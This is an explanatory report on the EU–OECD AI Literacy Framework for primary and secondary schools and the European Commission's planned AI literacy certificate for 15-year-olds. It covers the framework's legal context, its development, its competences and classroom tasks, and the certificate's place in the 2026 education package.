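# The EU–OECD AI literacy framework for schools and the student certificate planned on it

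## Background: what the EU and the OECD had published before the certificate plan

On 5 November 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, announced that it would pilot a certificate in AI literacy for 15-year-olds, starting in the 2027/28 school year. AI literacy here means the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs to understand AI systems, judge their outputs and use them responsibly. The certificate was one item in a much larger Education and Skills Package, which deals mostly with weak basic skills, teacher shortages and vocational training. On 18 June the Commission had published the AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary education together with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that collects statistics and advises governments. The framework sets out what pupils should understand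 about AI and be able to do with it. According to EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026), the Commission will use the framework as the basis for reference learning outcomes and guidance on assessment, and will pilot the certificate alongside them.

### Who decides what schools teach

The Commission cannot introduce either the framework or the certificate in schools on its own authority. Articles 165 and 166 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leave the content of teaching and the organisation of schooling to the member states. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026), dated 24 November, less than three weeks after the certificate announcement, repeats this point. Article 165 covers education in general and rules out harmonising national education laws.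 Article 166 covers vocational training, where the EU may "support and supplement" national action, according to the European Parliament's fact sheet on EU powers, *Higher education*. Some countries divide responsibility further. The German states and the Belgian language communities, for example, run their own school systems.

The EU can still spread good practice, set targets and standards, and provide money and expertise, according to the European Commission's *What the EU does*. It can also make recommendations. The November package contains two proposals for Council recommendations, which the ministers of the member states adopt together, one on basic skills and the other on the teaching profession. Such recommendations are not binding even after the ministers approve them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026),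 and both still awaited adoption on the day of the announcement, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). EUbusiness says the Commission itself will pilot the certificate. That probably makes it quick to design, but it gives no ministry a reason to offer it, and the news agency AFP, in Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026), noted that the EU does not control the education policies of its 27 members.

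EU projects in this field therefore tend to start with whichever governments want them. Two days before the package came out, the Commission set up a consortium to pool money and expertise for AI and digital services in schools, at the request of eight founding member states (CDE Almería, *La Comisión impulsa un paquete para mejorar las capacidades básicas*, 2026). Unlike China's education ministry, the EU cannot require schools to teach AI. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) recounts that the ministry imposed this requirement on primary and secondary schools in May 2025, and that Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils once cities began to make the courses compulsory that autumn.

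The OECD has even less formal power over schools. Its influence comes mostly from comparing countries, above all through PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Governments whose pupils do badly in PISA face criticism at home. The OECD is also using the framework for Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL), an additional test planned for PISA 2029. A country that ignores the framework but takes part in MAIL may therefore still have its pupils compared on something close to the framework's content. This gives the non-binding framework a fair amount of influence that does not depend on the EU treaty.

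### How the framework came about

The Commission and the OECD published a review draft for comment in May 2025. The copyright notice in that draft, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025), names only the OECD, acknowledges financial assistance from the EU and adds that the views in it "can in no way" count as the EU's official opinion. The final text carries a joint copyright and a milder disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect the EU's official opinion. The EU thus went from funder to co-publisher, but this may not mean much, because both bodies had presented the project as a joint initiative from the start.

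*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, the launch article on the framework's website (Rowe, 2026), reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries gave feedback on the draft. They included teachers, education leaders, policymakers, designers of learning materials, researchers and people from non-governmental organisations. The number measures reach but is weaker evidence of agreement, since people who take the time to comment on a draft about AI literacy are likely to think the subject worth teaching. They asked for material that teachers could use in existing lessons, without a new subject on the timetable, and for more attention to pupils' well-being and control over their own choices. In response, the drafters revised the competences and added descriptions of progress at three levels, along with classroom scenarios, some of which need no computer.

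The PISA Governing Board, on which representatives of the participating governments sit, approved the final text for the OECD on 8 April 2026. The Commission and the OECD presented it ten weeks later in Brussels, at an event with 150 policymakers, educators and others, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. In the European Commission's *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* (2026), Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for skills, called AI literacy "a foundational competence" and tied it to Europe's competitiveness, democracy and social cohesion.

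The front matter of the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the final framework, credits the Commission with co-funding the work and contributing expertise from earlier EU projects. CodeAI, an American education non-profit formerly called Code.org, managed the project, did the research, drafted the text and ran the rounds of feedback, and the front matter names seven of its people. TeachAI, a network for AI in education, also contributed ideas, and its *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter* presents the framework among the network's own AI literacy projects.

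Twelve experts advised on the draft, two of them only for part of the time:

| Based in | Members of the expert group |
|---|---|
| Europe | Romina Cachia (Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own research service), Kari Kivinen (European Intellectual Property Observatory), Lidija Kralj (independent expert, Croatia), Florian Rampelt (Stifterverband / KI-Campus, Germany), Thierry Viéville (INRIA, a French computing research institute) |
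| United States | Victor R. Lee (Stanford University), Tara Nattrass (Lenovo, until March 2025), Pati Ruiz (Digital Promise), Joseph South (ISTE+ASCD, an association of educators) |
| Canada | Cathy Adams (University of Alberta) |
| Uruguay | Victor Koleszar (Ceibal), Emiliano Pereiro (Ceibal, autumn 2025) |

Lenovo, a computer maker, is the only large technology company on the list, and Nattrass's participation ended two months before the review draft appeared. The list also has no members with an affiliation in Asia or Africa, and none whose stated employer is a school or an education ministry. Working teachers took part mainly through the consultation, and ministries through the PISA Governing Board.

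The framework is non-binding, so a ministry can use all of it, part of it or none of it. The OECD and the Commission address it to teachers, school leaders and education authorities, and they expect and encourage people to adapt it. They also state that it does not offer guidance on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. The licence lets anyone translate or rework the text, as long as they do not present the result as the official view of either body.

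In June the Commission was already pointing to the education package that came in November. Its call for evidence, the *Education Package 2040 Roadmap*, described the likely result as a communication, which is a policy paper without legal force, and classed it as an initiative "without an impact assessment". An impact assessment is the Commission's formal study of what a proposal would cost and achieve. Its absence is unsurprising for a policy paper, but it means that the case for the approach has to rest on evidence from elsewhere.

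### The guidance it sits beside

Three other texts cover related topics for different readers. The Commission's ethical guidelines for educators are for teachers and cover whether and how to use AI and pupils' data in teaching. The first edition came out in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of what now worries schools, such as homework written by a chatbot, was hardly an issue when the Commission drafted it. The Commission issued an updated edition in 2026.

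DigComp 3.0, the 2025 edition of the EU's digital competence framework, is for everybody and covers digital skills in general, from finding information to protecting personal data, in 21 competences across five areas. Velasco and colleagues describe how AI runs through the whole framework, with each of the more detailed statements labelled "AI-explicit" if it concerns AI directly or "AI-implicit" if AI is only in the background. Cachia co-wrote DigComp 3.0 and was also in the expert group for the school framework.

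The framework most similar to the EU–OECD one is the competency framework for students that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published in 2024. Both are voluntary and intended for schools. UNESCO groups its twelve competences by field: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. The Commission and the OECD group theirs by what a learner does, in four domains called Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI.

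Romano (2026), in *AILit Framework*, an entry on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, names DigComp and the UNESCO frameworks among the new framework's sources, together with two American frameworks, one from Digital Promise and one from AI4K12, an initiative for teaching AI in schools. The Commission justifies adding another framework by saying that education systems still lacked a shared definition of AI literacy and were introducing it unevenly, that misconceptions about AI were common, and that few people understood which ways of teaching with AI work. A new framework can plausibly help with the first of these problems, but whether it helps with the others depends on whether schools adopt it.

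### The legal duty on employers

EU law has one general duty of AI literacy, which concerns organisations and their staff. It is set out in Article 4 of the AI Act and has applied since February 2025. The article covers organisations that develop AI systems (providers) and those that use them in their work (deployers). In its original form, it required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates the systems for them. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

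Velasco and colleagues, writing for the European think tank interface, point out that the AI Act sets no threshold for sufficient AI literacy and that the Commission chose not to add one. The Commission's guidance does not prescribe a curriculum, test or certificate.

The EU then relaxed this duty, set out in Article 4, through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The change followed complaints that a uniform standard was disproportionate for small firms. Under the wording that negotiators provisionally agreed in May, an organisation has to take "measures to support the development of" literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. If an accountancy firm's staff clicked through an online course about chatbots and learned very little, the old text would have required the firm to argue that it had done its best to bring them up to a sufficient level.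 Under the new text, offering a reasonable course may be enough.

The amendment left stricter rules in place for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Under these rules, organisations that use such systems must train the people who operate them and ensure that a human can intervene. Velasco and colleagues treat these duties as already in force, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the same amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

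Article 4 has a narrow effect on schools. A school that uses an AI system is a deployer, so the duty covers its teachers. Pupils are not staff, and the article does not require anyone to teach them about AI. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the EU published a much fuller account of what children should know about AI and reduced what employers must do for adults' AI literacy.

### What the framework means by AI literacy

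The framework's definition of AI literacy draws on the AI Act's definition and earlier ones from the OECD and UNESCO, but is broader. The English version published by the European Commission defines AI literacy as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need "to thrive in a world influenced by AI". Learners who have it can engage with AI, create with it, manage it and shape it, and they also judge its advantages, its dangers and the ethical questions it raises. The review draft had the same definition, but with "design" instead of "shape".

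Attitudes are the main addition to the Act's list, and the purpose has changed too. The Act ties literacy to an informed decision about deploying a system, which an employer could at least try to check. "Thrive" is much harder to define, and "future-ready" gives a teacher almost no guidance on what to do in class. The abstract of the final text, in the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, states more plainly that learners should know how AI systems work, judge the quality of their output for themselves, and use them ethically and creatively. A teacher could set a task on each of these, so the abstract is the better guide to what the framework is for.

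The OECD and European Union distinguish AI literacy from the ability to operate AI tools. They write that merely interacting with the tools neither develops the knowledge and skills in the framework nor depends on them. A pupil can get passable essays from a chatbot for a year without learning why it sometimes invents sources. On this view, a class can also learn a good deal about how AI systems work without using one, through exercises with pencil and paper.

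The claim that using AI does not make people literate in it matters because most teenagers already use AI. The OECD and the Commission cite a 2025 survey by Google and the agency Livity in which 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15, and 96% of those aged 16 to 18, used AI tools for learning and creative tasks at least a few times a week. Google sells such tools, and the Commission's launch announcement gives a lower figure, 68% of teenagers, with no frequency of use. If practice alone made people literate, most of these pupils would already be making good progress, and schools could spend the hours on something else. The framework cites no study alongside the claim. It is plausible, much as years of watching television do not teach anyone how a newsroom checks a story. But the case for teaching AI literacy requires only that use leaves large gaps, not that it contributes nothing.

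## The competences the framework defines

The framework consists of four domains and 19 competences, each of which states something a learner should understand and be able to do. Engage with AI has seven competences, and Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI have four each. Every competence has three learner expectations, which describe it at basic, intermediate and advanced level. Each expectation comes with a short classroom task, and all 57 tasks are in the interactive edition on the AILit Framework website. The tasks are often the quickest way to understand what a competence means, because the competences themselves can be very general. For example, "Recognise AI's role and influence in different contexts" is broad, but its basic task is a game in which pupils sort smart-home devices, social media and apps by whether they use AI.

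### What goes into a competence

Each competence combines knowledge, skills and attitudes, which the framework lists separately. The knowledge list has 17 numbered statements in four groups. Statements 1.1 to 1.5 cover how AI systems work, 2.1 to 2.5 the data and human choices behind them, 3.1 to 3.4 their abilities and limits, and 4.1 to 4.3 their role in society. The statements differ a good deal in kind. For example, 3.3 is a technical point, that the same input can lead to different outputs, while 4.2 is a view about policy, that people should understand, audit and regulate AI systems to get the most benefit and the least harm from them.

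The seven skills are critical thinking, creativity, collaboration, communication, problem solving, computational thinking, and self and social awareness. The OECD and European Union present them as basic human abilities that matter especially where AI is involved. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into parts and stating it in a form a computer can process. Self and social awareness means noticing how AI affects one's own choices, other people and the environment. The framework also includes six attitudes: reflective, responsible, curious, innovative, adaptable and empathetic.

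Create 4, on authenticity and copyright, shows how a competence draws on the lists of knowledge, skills and attitudes. It uses statement 2.2, which includes the point that training data may contain copyrighted works and material obtained without consent. The skills for Create 4 are problem solving and self and social awareness, and the attitudes are responsible and empathetic. In the basic task, pupils examine AI-generated music that imitates a famous artist and discuss who deserves the credit. Pupils who knew nothing about training data could still say whether the imitation seemed fair, but they would miss the possibility that the system was trained on the artist's own recordings.

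The interactive edition and the OECD's PDF link the same knowledge statements to every competence except Create 1 and Create 4. In the PDF, Create 1 has exactly the same links as Engage 7, and Create 4 has the same links as Create 2, which looks like a copying error. The table uses the interactive edition's links because they fit the content better.

| Competence | What the learner does | Knowledge | Skills |
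|---|---|---|---|
| Engage 1 | Recognises where AI is at work and how it influences people | 1.4 | Self and social awareness |
| Engage 2 | Describes how AI systems work in words that clear up misconceptions | 1.3, 1.4 | Communication, computational thinking |
| Engage 3 | Decides whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output | 3.1, 3.2 | Critical thinking |
| Engage 4 | Examines how AI recommendations can inform or narrow people's views | 1.1, 3.2, 4.1 | Self and social awareness |
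| Engage 5 | Compares how AI systems use energy and natural resources | 1.5 | Self and social awareness |
| Engage 6 | Explains how AI could amplify biases in society | 2.1, 2.5, 4.1 | Critical thinking, self and social awareness |
| Engage 7 | Analyses whether a use of AI fits ethical principles and human values | 1.4, 4.1, 4.3 | Critical thinking, problem solving, self and social awareness |
| Create 1 | Uses AI to find new angles on original ideas | 3.1 | Creativity |
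| Create 2 | Visualises, prototypes and combines ideas with different AI systems | 1.4 | Collaboration, creativity |
| Create 3 | Directs generative AI to get feedback, refine results and reflect | 2.3, 3.3 | Computational thinking, creativity |
| Create 4 | Analyses how AI can protect or violate authenticity and intellectual property | 2.2 | Problem solving, self and social awareness |
| Manage 1 | Decides whether a task calls for AI | 3.1, 4.3 | Computational thinking, problem solving |
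| Manage 2 | Chooses the type of AI system that suits a task | 1.2, 1.4 | Computational thinking, problem solving |
| Manage 3 | Breaks a problem down and decides where AI should automate or assist | 1.1, 3.1 | Collaboration, computational thinking, problem solving |
| Manage 4 | Monitors and evaluates the use of AI while solving a problem | 4.1 | Collaboration, problem solving |
| Shape 1 | Investigates a system's purpose, intended users and limits | 1.2, 2.1 | Communication, problem solving, self and social awareness |
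| Shape 2 | Evaluates a system with criteria, test cases and user feedback | 1.2, 1.4 | Collaboration, computational thinking |
| Shape 3 | Designs a system with attention to how data affect its behaviour | 1.2, 2.2, 2.4 | Computational thinking, self and social awareness |
| Shape 4 | Improves a system for the benefit of people and society | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 | Computational thinking, problem solving, self and social awareness |

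The framework links the attitude "responsible" to 13 of the 19 competences but "empathetic" to only three. Critical thinking is also linked to only three, all of them in Engage, although the OECD and the EU place it at the centre of AI literacy. Evaluating a system for Shape 2 seems to require critical thinking too, so the links are probably meant to show emphasis rather than to be complete.

Statement 3.4 is not linked to any competence, though it would have fitted well under Shape 1. It is about transparency. People can explain how some AI systems reach their results, but for other systems this is difficult or impossible. The subject comes up in a few tasks, for example when pupils weigh a climate model's predictive power against how little anyone can see of its workings. But a teacher who plans lessons by following the links from the competences will not reach the statement.

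### Three levels, no ages

The levels do not correspond to ages or school years. The OECD and European Union explain that pupils start with very different knowledge and experience of AI, so teachers should begin from what their pupils already know and have experienced. They encourage teachers to turn the expectations into their own assessment categories and accept that nobody can cover everything in equal detail. They also want schools to adapt the tasks to local rules, especially when the tasks involve social media or classroom technology. The German edition already makes a small change of this kind, replacing the English text's vote on a class pet with a vote on a class trip.

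This arrangement suits teaching, but it does not specify what a pupil of a given age should be able to do. The OECD's review draft came slightly closer to doing so with portraits of four invented learners, which the final text does not include. One of them, 15-year-old Omar, set up a voice assistant to help his parents with the family schedule and the grocery list, noticed specific product recommendations on his social media feeds, and changed his account settings so that the system could not use the family's information for advertising.

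The wording usually makes the steps between levels clear. Learners at basic level mostly recognise or identify something, at intermediate level they compare or describe, and at advanced level they analyse, justify or design. The tasks do not always get harder to match. For Shape 1, pupils at basic level read model cards, which summarise how an AI system works, what data went into it and what it is for. At intermediate level they only have to explain in simple terms what a chatbot or a route planner does. For Shape 3, the basic task is to choose training data for a tool that sorts recycling, and the intermediate task is to group animals, for example by physical characteristics, and discuss what happens when a new animal fits no group. Eight-year-olds could probably do the animal task but might well struggle with the recycling one.

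### Engage with AI

The OECD calls Engage the foundational domain. It covers what people need when they come across AI, including people who never chose to use it.

Two of the framework's competences concern AI's influence on the pupils themselves. For Engage 1, pupils at advanced level study screenshots of chatbots and apps and look for features that may be there to persuade them or keep them coming back, such as "streak" counts, character names and overly agreeable answers. Engage 4 deals with predictive AI, such as recommendation feeds and spam filters, which finds patterns in existing data and estimates what is likely to come next. In the basic task, which could fit into an ordinary literature lesson, pupils recommend films and television programmes to a favourite character from a book, using evidence from the text, and then compare their reasoning with how an AI system makes recommendations.

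Engage 5, 6 and 7 cover the wider effects of AI. The tasks range from listing the classroom devices that need charging and cooling to exploring why facial recognition performs differently across groups. In one task for Engage 7, an AI tool uses someone's browsing history to advertise discounts, and the class weighs the money saved against the loss of privacy. Questions of fairness, privacy and accountability come up in all four domains, and ethics has no domain of its own. The framework justifies this by arguing that AI systems reflect human decisions at every stage, so nobody can fully understand a system without looking at those decisions.

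In Engage 2, pupils look at common phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", decide which of them mislead and why, and write better ones. At the advanced level, they explain how different tools produce outputs without attributing human qualities to them. The framework's own wording is not entirely consistent with this, since the subtitle of the Create domain is "Use AI as a creative partner while maintaining human agency", and "partner" could suggest a human quality.

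Engage 3, deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output, is probably closest to what most people would expect AI literacy to mean. It rests partly on statement 3.1, that AI can recognise patterns and create content but lacks critical thinking and context. It also rests on statement 3.2, which concerns generative AI. This kind of AI produces text, images, sound or code on request, and can make fabrications hard to tell from fact.

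At the basic level, pupils understand why they should check AI outputs and how to do it. In the task, they compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem, and its explanation, with the method their teacher taught them. Since they already have a reliable method, checking is fairly easy, and the exercise mainly builds the habit of checking.

At intermediate level, pupils check outputs for accuracy and relevance. They plan an itinerary for a tourist visiting the pupils' home town, and the teacher hands out restaurant recommendations from an AI tool. Pupils compare these with other sources to find any that are out of date, inaccurate or "hallucinated", meaning false information that the system presented as fact. Then they use their own knowledge of the town to decide whether the visitor would like the restaurants. A steakhouse may be open and well reviewed but still be a poor suggestion for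 a vegetarian.

At the advanced level, pupils have to justify their decisions. The teacher presents several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event. Pupils check them against trusted primary or secondary sources and argue for the one they would include in a final report. More than one interpretation may fit the facts, so looking up the answer is not enough. Pupils practise accepting and rejecting AI output more than revising it, which they do more in Create 3.

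The tasks for Engage 3 all involve subjects that pupils know something about or can check. The class has just learned the maths, the pupils live in the town, and trusted accounts of the historical event are available. A pupil who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medicine may not know which sources to trust or which details to doubt. How well someone can do Engage 3 therefore depends heavily on what they know about the subject, and the framework's knowledge statements don't cover this because they are all about AI.

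### Create with AI and Manage AI

According to the OECD and European Union, Create and Manage run in parallel, and both build on Engage. They depend on Engage because someone who cannot judge an AI's output has no good way to pick, for example, the three useful suggestions out of twenty.

In Create, pupils use AI to develop ideas of their own. In several tasks, they do their own work first. For Create 1, they brainstorm alone before they look at AI-generated ideas, and then discuss how the suggestions may affect their originality or confidence. In another task, they write arguments for a debate before they address AI-generated counterarguments from the teacher. For Create 3, they design a model of a geometric garden using ratios and proportions, and compare the dimensions an AI tool suggests with their own calculations.

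Create 2 involves the most hands-on use of AI tools. At basic level, pupils generate an image for a theme such as "winter" and explain how parts of their prompt, the instruction they typed, shaped the result. At advanced level, they combine several tools to design something like a light display that reacts to movement. They use a text generator to outline how the display should respond, an image generator to show the setup, and a coding assistant to draft the control code. They have to make the plan, pictures and code fit together, and ask classmates for feedback before they finish.

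Manage is about dividing work between people and AI systems. Manage 1, which concerns whether to use AI for a task, overlaps a good deal with Manage 3, which concerns which parts of a larger problem to hand over. In the advanced task for Manage 3, teams make two versions of the same product against the clock, one with AI and one without. Before starting the AI version, they decide which steps to leave to AI. Afterwards they compare the results, revise the division and explain how it affected the product's quality and trustworthiness. The comparison makes this one of the better tasks in the framework, because a team may find that the AI version was worse or took just as long.

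Manage 2 requires some technical understanding. A rule-based system follows instructions that people have written, as a thermostat does. A machine-learning system finds patterns in examples, as image recognition and translation software do. At the basic level, pupils direct a classmate, who plays a robot, in sorting pictures of rubbish by fixed criteria, and watch what happens when a picture matches none of them. They then explore how a system might sort better if it could use patterns from data, such as the results of a class survey.

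Manage 4 covers supervising AI during a task. A class might watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should override the algorithm. At the advanced level, pupils plan a campaign on a local issue such as food waste and use AI tools for messages or pictures. They periodically compare the results with what their audience needs, and take work back from the tools if the material is misleading or does not meet those needs.

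### How the competences combine in one essay

Suppose a pupil has to write a history essay on why the Berlin Wall fell, at a school that allows some help from AI.

She begins with Manage 1, the competence of deciding whether to use AI and for what. Its advanced task almost exactly matches her situation. Pupils go through the steps of writing an essay, from choosing a topic to proofreading, and identify which ones AI could help with and which need their own voice and reasoning. They also consult the school's guidelines. She decides to do the research, the argument and the draft herself, and to use a chatbot only for comments on the draft.

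A student's draft argues that a failing economy brought down the Berlin Wall. To get useful comments on it, she needs Create 3, directing generative AI. Even at the basic level, this competence includes knowing that a prompt with context and constraints leads to better feedback than just asking "Is this good?" She pastes in the assignment, asks for the weakest points in her argument and tells the AI not to rewrite anything. She runs the prompt twice because the same input can produce different outputs (knowledge statement 3.3), and she leaves out her name and school because AI systems can gather data from conversations (knowledge statement 2.3).

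The feedback's one criticism is that her draft leaves out the protests in Leipzig. Its two suggestions are to mention that 700,000 people marched there on 9 October 1989 and that Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the opening of the border.

She then checks these points in her textbook and on a museum's website, which is Engage 3. She accepts the criticism that she missed the protests, because they were important. She revises the number, which is about ten times too high, since the usual estimate for that march is around 70,000. She rejects the claim about Gorbachev because it is wrong. An East German official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told a press conference on 9 November that new travel rules applied immediately, and crowds went to the crossings that evening.

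Create 4 applies before the student hands in her essay. At intermediate level, it includes knowing when to credit AI, when to ask permission and when to avoid using it. Her school asks for a note on any AI help, so she writes one, and she makes sure the new passage on Leipzig is in her own words. For the advanced Create 3 task, she would also mark the main changes between the first draft and the final version, show which came from the tool and which from her own thinking, and write a short reflection on why she used, adapted or ignored each suggestion.

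Her work went from Manage to Create, then to Engage and back to Create. The framework presents the domains in sequence "to reflect a potential learning approach", according to the AILit Framework website, but people who use the competences will move back and forth between them. The competences helped her produce a more accurate essay and be honest about how she wrote it, but they do not guarantee that she learned much history. The OECD and the EU warn that pupils who use AI may hand in better work without any lasting gain in learning.

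### Working without AI

Only about seven of the 57 tasks clearly require pupils to use a generative AI tool themselves, and five of those belong to Create 2 and Create 3. In many others, such as the one on restaurant recommendations, the teacher can run the tool beforehand and bring the output to class. Quite a few need no AI at all, such as listing classroom devices, grouping animals or having a classmate play a robot. Schools with few devices, or with pupils too young for the tools, can therefore use most of the framework.

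Pupils can also show competence by deciding against AI. According to the OECD's launch article, refusing AI or limiting its use "can be a responsible and informed choice", and several competences leave room for it. In one task for Manage 1, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils go to corners of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" and "Not Sure". They then defend their choices and switch corners if a classmate convinces them. For Manage 3, pupils classify problems such as predicting the weather or comforting a friend, and discuss whether AI could help and whether they need it. At advanced level, Manage 2 includes the question of whether to use AI at all. The environment can also be a reason to refuse, and the OECD and the EU want users to ask whether there is an alternative that takes fewer resources.

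The freedom to refuse has limits, though, because even at the basic level Create 2 expects learners to "use AI to generate an image, story or model". A pupil who declined every time, perhaps because of the environmental costs covered in Engage 5, could show excellent judgement under Manage 1 but would produce no evidence of Create 2. The framework does not resolve this conflict. It hardly matters in teaching, since teachers can choose which competences to stress, but it would matter more in an assessment that covered all four domains.

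### Shape AI

In Shape, the most technical domain, pupils investigate, evaluate, design and improve AI systems so that they learn to see them as the result of human decisions rather than as inevitable. They do not have to develop commercial products. The OECD suggests that schools may need help from computer science teachers, AI initiatives or community partners.

Much of the domain still needs no programming. In the advanced task for Shape 1, pupils discuss how a navigation app that saves some drivers time may send more traffic, noise and danger through certain neighbourhoods. For Shape 2, they work in pairs. Each pupil drafts a proposal for an AI tool, questions their partner about the partner's proposal, and fills in a model card for it that covers its intended and unintended users, its uses and its impacts. For Shape 3, the class votes on a pet, draws a bar chart and compares the result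 with surveys of the year group and the whole school. Pupils then consider how an AI system's recommendations might change with the data behind it. The pet survey teaches this difficult idea well because pupils can see for themselves that a larger and more varied group may want something different from their class.

In the advanced task for Shape 4, teams design or modify a model that uses local environmental data to warn people with asthma about health risks. They decide which data to include, how the model should generate its predictions and how people should receive the alerts, then test and refine the system with feedback. Few schools could do this properly without a teacher who knows some computer science.

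According to the English text, Shape is "feasible to achieve" once learners have the competences of the other three domains. The German edition is stricter and advises schools to focus on Shape only then. That condition makes sense for the asthma model, but much less for the basic task in the same competence, in which pupils talk about everyday problems at school and suggest simple changes to AI tools, such as clearer instructions. Pupils can do that before they have mastered prompting. A teacher could reasonably apply the condition to the advanced level and start the easier parts of Shape much sooner.

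### What changed after the review draft

The review draft had 22 competences, according to the OECD and the Commission, and the final version has 19. An annex summarises the consultation and its main themes but does not list the competences that the drafters merged or dropped. The domain descriptions point to one likely merger. In the OECD's draft, both Create and Manage involved writing instructions for AI systems. Create included refining output "through prompts and feedback", and Manage included guiding it "with clear instructions". In the final version, only Create 3 is mainly about prompting.

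The fourth domain, formerly "Designing AI", is now called "Shape AI". The new name fits better, since Shape 1 and Shape 2 are mostly about examining and evaluating systems, which pupils can do without designing anything.

The draft promised learning scenarios for each competence, divided into primary and secondary education. The final version replaced that division with basic, intermediate and advanced levels. Respondents to the consultation had asked for such levels more often than for any other practical aid. The drafters used a report by ETS, an American testing organisation, as a guide for the progression.

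Respondents also thought the draft was too positive about AI. The edits to its tone were small, but nearly all made it more cautious. According to the draft, AI "excels at" pattern recognition and automation; in the final version, it can perform such tasks. The draft defined problem solving as determining when and how to use AI, and the final definition adds whether to use it. Innovative learners in the draft "believe AI can be a powerful tool for creating positive change". In the final version, they are open to using AI deliberately and recognise it as a possible tool.

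The final version also gives more space to self-regulation and well-being. *From Draft to Dialogue*, AILit Framework's article on the consultation, reports calls for pupils to learn to recognise manipulation, regulate their emotions and set boundaries. The OECD and the EU cite an American survey by Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, tools that hold personal conversations with users. The framework therefore now has "reflective" as a sixth attitude, and its first knowledge statement opens with the words "AI is not human." The description of critical thinking covers the effects of AI on mental health, especially for people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Under self and social awareness, pupils should adjust their own habits and avoid uses that harm others, such as deepfakes and cyberbullying.

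The framework covers emotional reliance on chatbots and limits on one's own use mostly in the skills, the attitudes and the introduction. None of the 19 competences deals mainly with either. The nearest are Engage 1, with its advanced task on persuasive design, and Engage 2, with its emphasis on AI as a nonhuman tool. Schools that work only from the list of competences could easily miss the framework's coverage of the risk respondents raised.

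The knowledge statements also changed. The draft had 19 in five groups, one of which was about work. The three statements in that group covered how AI automates tasks and changes industries so that people have to retrain, how people must decide which tasks suit machines, and why humans must remain responsible for decisions that call for judgement. The final list has no statement on how AI is changing jobs, although Manage covers the division of tasks between people and AI, and statement 4.1 emphasises human agency. The framework mentions working life mainly in passing, for instance in a basic task for Manage 4 in which pupils look at how people use AI in sport, journalism and music and discuss when a human should play a more active role.

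## How the certificate pilot builds on the framework

The announcement of 5 November gives the certificate only half a sentence, and the other half promises the learning outcomes and assessment guidance based on the framework. The sentence appears in English on EUbusiness and in Spanish on the site of CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre at a Spanish university. The two texts match so closely, here and elsewhere, that both evidently follow the Commission's wording. The link between the framework and the certificate therefore probably comes from the Commission and not from reporters. Xinhua and The Brussels Times mention the certificate without the framework.

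The link is indirect, though. Read strictly, the phrase about the framework applies only to the learning outcomes and the guidance, and the certificate is just mentioned after them in the same sentence. The natural plan would be to turn the framework into learning outcomes for particular ages, write guidance on how to assess them, and then test 15-year-olds on those outcomes. The Commission can drop, simplify or add things at each step, so the certificate could build on the framework and still cover only a quarter of it.

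Basing a certificate on the framework would also be a new use for the text, which the European Commission presented in June as guidance for teachers and policymakers. A teacher who finds Engage 5, on energy and natural resources, too difficult or too dull can leave it for another year, but the people who write a test have to decide whether to include it.

### The certificate's place in the package

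The Education and Skills Package has four priorities, and the certificate belongs to the second.

| Priority | Main measures | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills | A proposed Council recommendation, long-term partnerships between schools in different countries, and a network of advisory services for schools | Partnerships and network from 2027 |
| Digital tools and AI | The consortium for digital services in schools, learning outcomes and assessment guidance for AI literacy, the certificate, and a European Healthy Screens Pledge | Consortium set up on 3 November 2026, certificate pilot from 2027/28 |
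| Teaching profession | A second proposed Council recommendation, and academies for new teachers and school leaders | Academies from 2027 |
| Vocational training | Short training modules written with industry, new training centres run with companies, and a marketplace for training abroad | Modules from 2027, centres from 2028 |

The advisory network could matter for the certificate because it will help schools with "digital and AI readiness", among other subjects. The Commission also plans 30 regional advisory services with money from Erasmus+, the EU's education programme. The Brussels Times mentions Erasmus+ support for these services and the school partnerships, but no funding source or amount for the certificate.

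The digital part of the package seems to have begun as a separate plan and later become part of a broader one. Binder's *2030 Roadmap on the future of digital education and skills*, an entry in the European Parliament's tracker of EU initiatives, reports that the European Commission's 2026 work programme promised a roadmap on digital education for the third quarter of that year. In March, the European Union's *Union of Skills* (2026) listed support for basic skills and cooperation between schools in different countries among the aims of the coming education package. By the summer, the Commission was asking for comments on a "2040 Roadmap" that covered basic skills, teachers and digital education.

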